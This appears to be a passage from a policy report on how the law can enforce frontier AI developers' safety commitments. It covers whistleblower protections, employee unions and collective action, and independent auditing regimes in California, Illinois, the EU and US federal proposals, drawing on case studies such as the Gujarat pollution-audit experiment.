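| Who has protection | Covered employees; other employees when they report a breach of law | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
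| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger"; security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they can tell outside the company | Attorney General and federal authorities; under the general law, other government agencies | Public authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
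| Compulsory arbitration | Allowed | Void | Void |

The European rules go furthest on public disclosure. They can protect someone who goes to the press because authorities did not act in time, or because the danger to the public is imminent. Authorities must also generally give the whistleblower feedback within three months, whereas SB 53 sets no deadline for California's Attorney General to answer an employee. Ganz and Koch thought that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU AI Office, which has opened its own reporting channel. The office could use the information, but European employment law would give little protection to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

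The federal bill covers violations of federal law, but the duty to follow a safety framework currently comes from state law. An engineer who reported a missing test would therefore have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which is harder to show than the missing test itself. The bill's remedies are much stronger than California's. A dismissed employee would get their job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees. They would complain first to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days.

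Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. The original bill was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026), and Congress had yet to pass the defence bill later that month. If neither route succeeds before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

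### What 30 whistleblowers did

Legal rights matter only if employees use them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what moved people in other industries to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

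- At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80 per cent of these insiders were mid-level staff or executives.
- Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside it.
- At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive. A third also had a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive.
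- Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, including 20 to 30 per cent who lost their jobs unjustly. Four of the 30 received death threats.
- Fear of retaliation had weighed against reporting in at least 43 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40 per cent.

The move from internal to external reporting suggests that an internal channel will handle many problems first, and that employees need somewhere else to report when it fails. The wrongdoing was usually still going on when they reported it. In cases with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

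These figures describe only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known, so the study cannot show which protections would have persuaded employees who stayed silent. Retaliation makes a better news story, which may inflate the retaliation figure, and the focus on well-known people probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Even with a representative sample of 30, the retaliation figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. A 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers gives some support to the finding on motives. It also found that integrity, justice and altruism came first, even though these whistleblowers could have earned large rewards.

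The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders, surveyed employees of frontier AI developers. Every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch, who founded the initiative, and Ganz reported this result in Transformer without giving the number of respondents. People who answer a whistleblower charity's survey may also be unusually worried, so the result shows that such distrust exists but not how common it is. Whether government agencies deserve this distrust depends on their staff and expertise.

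### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the sanctions their information leads to. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, although awards are often for tips from earlier years. Between 2010 and 2023 the programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with a higher percentage if the penalties are small, because AI researchers who report their employers may give up unusually well-paid careers.

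The same percentages would produce small rewards under the state AI laws. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would give the employee between $100,000 and $300,000. Under the SEC's rules the employee would get nothing, since the agency pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Ten per cent of a $600 million EU fine would be $60 million, but the EU directive does not provide for rewards, and neither does the federal bill. A reward programme for frontier AI would therefore need either much larger penalties or money from another source.

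If courts counted each day of a violation separately, an employee paid a percentage of the penalty could also earn more by waiting to report it, while the public would want to hear about a skipped evaluation before the model is released. A fixed payment for information that leads a developer to correct a breach would remove this incentive to wait. Beri and Baker also consider the objection that rewards attract false tips. They argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as the office seldom punishes anyone based on one. On the objection that rewards weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, they report that experiments have produced conflicting results.

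### Agreements to stay silent

Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal a company's information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, even using only public facts. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to mention that they had signed it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

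In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar staff from criticising them over such risks, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked for a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

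SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. It also requires the developer to offer an anonymous reporting channel, although that channel leads only to the company itself. A contract that forbids public criticism can still be lawful. The act refers to "an employee" and doesn't mention former employees, although the pressure to sign such contracts usually comes when someone is leaving. The federal bill covers former employees and contractors and forbids waivers, but it too protects only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company.

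Some employees have warned the public anyway. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls, but legislators came under pressure to act. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed Congress, so it is hard to tell how much effect the resignation had.

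A resignation draws attention to danger in general, but gives a prosecutor nothing to act on unless the person also describes a breach. The company also loses an employee who might have objected to the next breach, and that person loses access to new evidence. Someone who wants a developer to follow its framework would usually achieve more by sending the Attorney General a dated record of a skipped test than by publishing a widely read post.

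Employees who stay and raise concerns also face risks. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can establish whether the dismissal was retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof is meant for such disputes, but an objection to a product launch may not concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act.

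### Trade secrets, false alarms and candour

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let some of them use the law unfairly against companies. The companies feared losing trade secrets and having disputes made public. These concerns are a reasonable argument against protecting every leak to the press, since a company cannot take back its training methods once they are online. They are a much weaker argument against protecting more employees who report confidentially. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Federal law already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

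False alarms are a more practical concern. An engineer who sees one page of a release log may not know that another team repeated the test overnight. Each mistaken report takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, and a company under investigation may delay a release that was safe. Requiring "reasonable cause" discourages careless reports. A government whistleblower office could also include an advice body to help people judge whether they meet that standard, as Beri and Baker suggest. Because there are only a handful of developers, there should be far fewer reports than the 25,000 tips the SEC receives each year, unless large rewards attract people with little to report.

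The objection about candour is that people will put less in writing if their colleagues can report it. Safety work depends on researchers who speculate about worst cases in messages and draft reports. If any colleague might send those drafts to the Attorney General, a cautious manager will ask for phone calls instead, leaving no written evidence for a regulator who later needs it. SB 53 may make this worse by giving its special rights only to people who work on risk. A product manager who worries about informants has a reason to keep the safety team out of meetings about a release. If every employee had the same rights, excluding the safety team would no longer protect the manager, because the engineers and lawyers still in the meetings could report too.

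## Unions and other collective action by employees

An engineer who acts alone in reporting a skipped evaluation may have to rely on a court to reverse her dismissal months later. If forty colleagues ask about the evaluation together, the company cannot easily tell who first noticed that it was skipped, or dismiss them all. Employees of frontier developers have begun to act together, mostly by signing open letters. Employees at Google DeepMind in London are about to vote on a union.

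### Why self-regulation needs organised workers

By the early 2000s, American courts and agencies were rewarding employers for policing themselves. Cynthia Estlund examined this trend in *Reconstituting the Law of the Workplace in an Era of Self-Regulation* (2004 draft, published 2005). The draft begins with Wal-Mart, which announced a new compliance team while facing wage claims and a sex discrimination case with 1.6 million plaintiffs. Wal-Mart also promised software to make sure that staff took their breaks and did no unpaid work. Cashiers would have known whether store managers had changed their behaviour, which a judge could not tell from the announcement.

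In *Corporate Self-Regulation and the Future of Workplace Governance*, Estlund (2009) thought self-regulation was here to stay and might even work better than lawsuits. But she warned that it can collapse into deregulation when the state steps back and employees have no collective voice inside the firm. Applying Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of tripartism, she called for "no self-regulation, and no self-regulatory privileges, without employee representation", meaning that the law should reward a firm for policing itself only if its workers have an organised part in the system.

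Most American firms have no union, so Estlund needed a substitute for one. She gave the central role to independent monitors, who would visit the workplace regularly and answer to the workers and the public. Employees could tell a monitor what they would not dare tell their manager. Whistleblowers and workers' own lawyers would add pressure, and could keep doing so if the firm captured the public agency. In her later book, *Regoverning the Workplace*, she argued that even generous legal rights often go unenforced when nobody represents the workers who hold them.

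The state AI laws give frontier developers an unusually large privilege of this kind, because each company writes the rules it must follow. None of the three states requires employee representation in return. SB 53's anonymous channel lets an individual employee report to management, but no representative chosen by the staff sees the report or the company's answer.

### What a union changes

Under US workplace safety law, a union can request an inspection, so no individual worker has to sign the complaint. Its representative can accompany the inspector and point out machines that a manager would have passed by. A union can also bargain over procedures, such as who may stop a production line. Most union contracts allow dismissal only for just cause and let an outside arbitrator decide whether the employer had just cause.

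At a frontier developer with such a contract, the engineer from the last section could take her doubt about the release log to an elected representative. The representative would ask management for the test records on behalf of the whole staff, and management would not learn who had raised the concern. If the company fired her anyway, it would have to justify the decision to the arbitrator, and she would not have to find and pay a lawyer.

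Researchers have found that unions considerably affect how officials enforce safety law. Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, compared union and non-union factories using 1985 records. According to Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, he found large differences in how likely factories were to be inspected, how often a worker representative took part, how many violations inspectors cited and how much the factories paid in penalties. But workers may be more likely to form unions in dangerous factories, and those factories would attract inspectors anyway.

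To separate the effect of unions from other differences between workplaces, Sojourner and Yang (2022) studied close union elections. A workplace where the union won with 51 per cent of the vote is probably much like one where it lost with 49 per cent, so later differences between them are probably due to the union. Using enforcement records since 1985, they found that a union victory led to more inspections, including more with a union representative present, as well as more cited violations and higher penalties. The result applies most directly to workplaces where the staff were evenly divided.

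More citations could mean that inspectors find more of the existing hazards or that the workplace has more hazards. Figures from construction suggest that unions also reduce hazards. Safety+Health's *Report links construction unions to safer worksites* describes a comparison of more than 37,000 inspections in 2019, nearly 2,900 of them at union sites. Inspectors were 19 per cent less likely to cite union sites and found 34 per cent fewer violations per inspection there. This is a simple comparison, and union contractors may differ from others in size or type of work.

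Joint safety committees of workers and managers seem to depend on unions for much of their effect. Reilly, Paci and Holl estimated in 1995 that British factories had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees where unions chose all the worker members of the committee than where management alone decided on safety. Weil reported in 1999 that the gap in enforcement between union and non-union workplaces in Oregon grew after the state made committees compulsory in the early 1990s. A likely reason is that union members could use the committees without fearing for their jobs. A law requiring every frontier developer to have a staff safety committee might therefore achieve little if the company chose the committee's members.

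None of this research covers workers who were protecting somebody else. A miner who reports a weak roof can see the danger and may be saving his own life. An AI researcher who reports a skipped biological test would mostly be protecting strangers from an event that may never happen, and a delayed release could cost her money. The studies suggest that organised workers help inspectors find the problems those workers want found. AI staff may or may not want skipped tests found, and their record so far is mixed.

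### Project Maven and what followed at Google

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In a 2020 survey of six years of activism by AI researchers, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, attributed successes like this to a shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since many employers were competing for few skilled people. Belfield warned that neither was certain to last.

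Google removed its commitment from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Maven continued without Google, and the US has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A petition can win a concession when management fears losing employees, but the petitioners cannot enforce it once that fear has passed.

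Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. A campaign group put the eventual total at about 50. Google said the people it dismissed had physically disrupted its offices. Some of them said they had not taken part in the sit-ins, and they complained to the federal labour board, which has not publicly decided the case (HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

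DeepMind's London staff then sought more permanent power through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige management to negotiate with the union. Only existing members voted, so the figure does not measure support among the thousand or more staff whom the union wants to represent. The members asked for an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, the return of the 2018 commitment, an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff might stop working on improvements to Gemini.

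Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, a union can ask Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to order recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). By 1 December the staff were preparing for a ballot covering about 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Management now argues that a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay, not over which projects staff work on. This is close to the legal default in Britain, where compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. To get an ethics body or a right to refuse work, the union would have to persuade Google to agree to more than the law requires.

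About 7,000 Google employees in Britain can now meet organisers from another union, Prospect, in the company's offices, under an agreement that does not cover DeepMind. *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* (UA.News) reports that Google signed the agreement to comply with a new employment law. Prospect has a similar agreement with Meta (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). These agreements let a union recruit but do not require the company to negotiate with it.

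### Open letters and pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest joint action by AI staff so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. About a third of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

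The signatories asked nothing of their own employers, and several of them were company leaders. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Both companies welcomed the statement. The statement is good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development is widespread among staff, but it does not test whether they can make a company act against its wishes.

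A dispute at OpenAI over political money is a better test of collective action by employees. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political spending group that opposes strong AI safety regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to clarify the company's links to the group (Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. In late September Brockman told colleagues in an internal message that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more (quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*).

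Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support state AI laws that it would once have resisted (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid advance of its technology. The companies' executives also faced public hostility and a run of safety incidents, and they expected some regulation whatever they did. The staff's influence on Brockman is easier to believe, because he cited their reaction as a reason.

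On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three deny being the source of a leak to the press. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nobody independent reviewed the evidence before the company dismissed them. A contract that allowed dismissal only for just cause would have let an arbitrator review it afterwards.

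In September a former OpenAI employee announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments" (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). This is much closer to enforcing a safety framework than the earlier campaigns were. The DeepMind union's demands concern military use, the July statement concerned government policy, and the dispute at OpenAI concerned donations. Staff in those campaigns did not insist that a developer carry out a particular test it had promised.

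### Where the power comes from and how long it may last

AI researchers have more bargaining power than most workers because companies can't easily replace them. Competition for the most sought-after researchers has raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has made no layoffs in years.

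Much of this pay is in shares. Researchers who have already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to be dismissed, but those whose shares are still locked up have a direct interest in the company's growth. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list on the stock market within the next year, and a public dispute about a dangerous model just before a listing could cost each employee who holds shares a great deal. Steinhorn gives stock options as one reason why tech unions are rare. Only 3.7 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent in other industries.

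The effect of a strike would also depend on who joined it. Training would soon slow down if the engineers who keep the computing clusters running stopped work, but it could continue with fewer people watching it if only the safety team stopped. A safety team that wants to delay a model therefore needs support from colleagues who don't work on safety.

AI may soon reduce developers' need for employees, and with it the employees' bargaining power. The July signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI agents can run the experiments, management can wait out a strike that would have stopped the work in 2024. DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* likewise urges staff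 to act quickly, because automation could begin to make them obsolete as early as next year. A staff agreement that gave representatives a lasting right to see test records would be more valuable than a single concession, because the right could outlast the bargaining power that won it.

### What labour law allows

American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include political advocacy if it relates to their interests as employees. A protest about layoffs clearly qualifies, but one about the risk that a model poses to the public may not, because most of the people at risk are not employees.

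The law also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to assign or direct other people's work or to discipline them. Courts exclude managers who set company policy. A scientist who leads a testing team, or who decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, could well fall into one of these groups, so those who know most about a model's risks may have the weakest right to organise. The company could dismiss an excluded scientist for joining a protest that would be protected activity for a junior colleague.

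If most eligible employees choose a union, the company has to negotiate with it about pay, hours and other working conditions. It does not have to negotiate about decisions at the core of the business, such as what to sell. No court has applied these rules to a dispute over AI safety.

| What staff want | Must the company negotiate with a recognised union? | Does the law protect staff who strike over it? |
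|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for just cause | Yes | Yes |
| Terms for people whose jobs AI takes over | Yes | Yes |
| A larger safety team | Arguable, as a question of workload | Arguable |
| A later release date for a model | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

Even a protected striker may find that the company has hired a permanent replacement. Astral Codex Ten argues that such limits matter little for top researchers, because a company would be very unlikely to risk losing dozens of them at once. This is plausible for a few famous scientists, but much less so for the engineer who reads the release log. The three dismissals in October also suggest that OpenAI is willing to lose well-known safety researchers.

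The same blog proposes agreements between staff at rival companies. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to build a type of model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, neither company would have to fear the other building it first. Executives who made such an agreement would risk an antitrust case, whereas the law gives unions more room. But according to the blog, this example may be at the edge of what is legal, and Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model.

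Employees in much of continental Europe can elect a works council, which the employer must inform and consult. In Germany, the council must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, and it can bring in an expert when it has to assess the use of AI at work. These rights concern how technology affects employees, so a council could question software that tracks researchers but could not veto the release of a chatbot. The rights also have limited practical reach because the leading Western developers do most of their research in the United States and Britain.

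### When staff protect the company

The most effective collective action by AI staff to date helped undo a board's attempt to control its chief executive. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman.

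Employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. They also had respectable reasons, since the board had told them almost nothing and many believed that the company and its mission would fall apart.

A union could also side with management against an overseer in good faith. It has to represent the majority of its members, and most employees of a large developer work on products, sales and infrastructure. If a regulator proposed to halt a model for three months, those members might reasonably ask their union to oppose it. Unions also defend members whom an employer accuses of misconduct, so a union could end up defending an engineer who skipped a test.

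A law could require each large frontier developer to let employees elect a few safety representatives, and to show those representatives its unredacted framework and the test records behind each transparency report. A single representative could report a breach to the Attorney General, even if most colleagues wanted the model released on time. The law would have to protect representatives from dismissal and let safety staff vote separately, so that the sales department could not choose all of them.

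Labour groups have not yet won anything like this. They were part of the coalition that supported SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but no role in checking whether developers follow their frameworks. Estlund's independent monitors would be another way to limit the influence of a loyal or frightened workforce, because a monitor can hear from the few employees who disagree without needing the others' support.

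## Independent auditors

Independent auditors are the nearest equivalent in frontier AI law to Estlund's independent monitors. An auditor is an outsider who examines a developer's records and reports on whether the developer has done what it promised. An auditor could find the skipped biological test that the engineer noticed in the release log, without the engineer having to report it herself. However, the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor.

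### An Illinois audit from start to finish

SB 315, an act of the Illinois General Assembly, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later. This requirement would cover the engineer's company, which skipped the biological test it had promised for the final version of a model.

The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Under these rules, a developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire a different auditor the next year, and it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

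The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and make no false statements. The auditor does not have to check the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, which is broader than the act's text. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking a company's controls, but there are none yet for deciding whether a test of a model's biological capabilities was good enough.

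The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. In this example, the auditor could ask for the release log and the test report and compare the version numbers. The developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect valuable secrets, but an auditor without a copy of the log may struggle to prove later what was in it. The act does not mention interviews, so the auditor might never meet the engineer.

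The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor would have to decide whether one skipped test is material. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its duties. This assessment could be the most useful part of the report, because an auditor could reveal that the head of safety has no authority to delay a release.

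Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may still redact the report if officials ask for access to it, so the Attorney General may see no more than the public does. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

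A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. However, skipping a promised test breaches the framework, and the Attorney General can sue over that breach. The audit report would help the Attorney General find it. Failing to have the audit done is a separate violation.

The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an audit of a full year's compliance cannot appear before 2029.

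### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework does not judge whether the framework is adequate. If the developer had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor could find that it had substantially complied even though nobody tested the final model. To judge adequacy, the auditor needs a standard that the developer did not write, and Illinois does not provide one.

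One reason to limit auditors to checking compliance is that two competent auditors who compare the same release log with the same promise should reach the same answer. They might disagree about how much biological testing is enough, because experts do. Another reason is that an auditor who settled that question would be setting public policy, with no duty to consult anyone or explain the decision to voters.

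*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of only repeating the company's tests. Auditing against best practice works better when best practice is stricter than the company's framework than when the whole industry has the same weakness. The state would have to set a minimum standard to address an industry-wide weakness.

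### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the government required heavily polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

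- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 per cent of them exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were choosing numbers that let the factories pass.

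Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Factory owners also had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could shut their factories down. An honest audit might change much less at a developer that expects no penalty. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety test. But the experiment applies well to compliance audits, since a second auditor can reread a release log about as easily as a technician can resample a chimney.

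The old system could corrupt auditors even without a secret deal over fees, because an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. Illinois and California both prohibit paying for a favourable result, but such rules do not stop auditors from expecting to lose a client over an unfavourable one.

### California's registered auditors and voluntary verifiers

California has passed rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405*, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The framework duties in California and Illinois are so similar that an auditor checking a Californian developer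 for Illinois would probably have to register as well.

Registered auditors must keep to these rules:

- They may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although an ordinary fee is allowed.
- They may not audit a system or process that they helped to design or run.
- They may not use staff who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months.
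- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit continues.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text dropped this rule, so an auditor can apply for a job at the company days after giving it a favourable report.

The auditor must tell the company what it examined and found, how to fix each deficiency, and what it could not assess because of gaps in access or evidence. It must keep its supporting documents for ten years. The auditor's employees can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate the auditor and remove it from the registry. However, AB 1405 does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the company, so the state and the public might not learn that the biological test was skipped even if the auditor found out.

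SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency will designate them for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, and can withdraw the designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. But no company has to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard" instead of checking legal compliance, but the final definition of a covered audit omits this option.

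A developer might still want an audit because it could affect lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an auditor's adherence to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq's legal guide, this lets courts treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers to the audit having taken place, not to its result. If a court gave a developer much credit for that alone, it would repeat the mistake Edelman found in how judges treated grievance procedures. A plaintiff could also use the audit to show that the developer knew about a flaw and did nothing.

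### Verifiers inside the companies

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster. Executive Order N-9-26 requires it to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists proposals to place a verification organisation inside each developer's laboratories, verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments against adequate standards, and have independent third parties write the safety plans.

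A verifier on site could catch problems that a yearly visit would miss. When OpenAI's staff were unsure in September whether to stop a training run that had reached the internet, such a verifier could have asked why the run was continuing. But being on site does not guarantee good judgement, as the record of American meat inspectors shows. The state would also need to rotate the verifiers to limit the risk that developers capture them.

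Having outsiders write the safety plans would deal with weak frameworks directly, but the organisation that wrote a developer's plan should not also audit it. AB 1405 already forbids auditors from evaluating their own work. California would therefore need at least two qualified organisations for each developer, though the same two could swap roles for another developer.

The recommendations that followed in November go further than either law. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Auditors could then judge whether a developer's procedures are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows them. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the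 state to consider assigning auditors to companies, which is close to what Gujarat did. They would put a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, developers would have slightly more reason to choose a cheap audit.

None of this is law, but Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan has good prospects because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses.

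### Auditors under the White House accord

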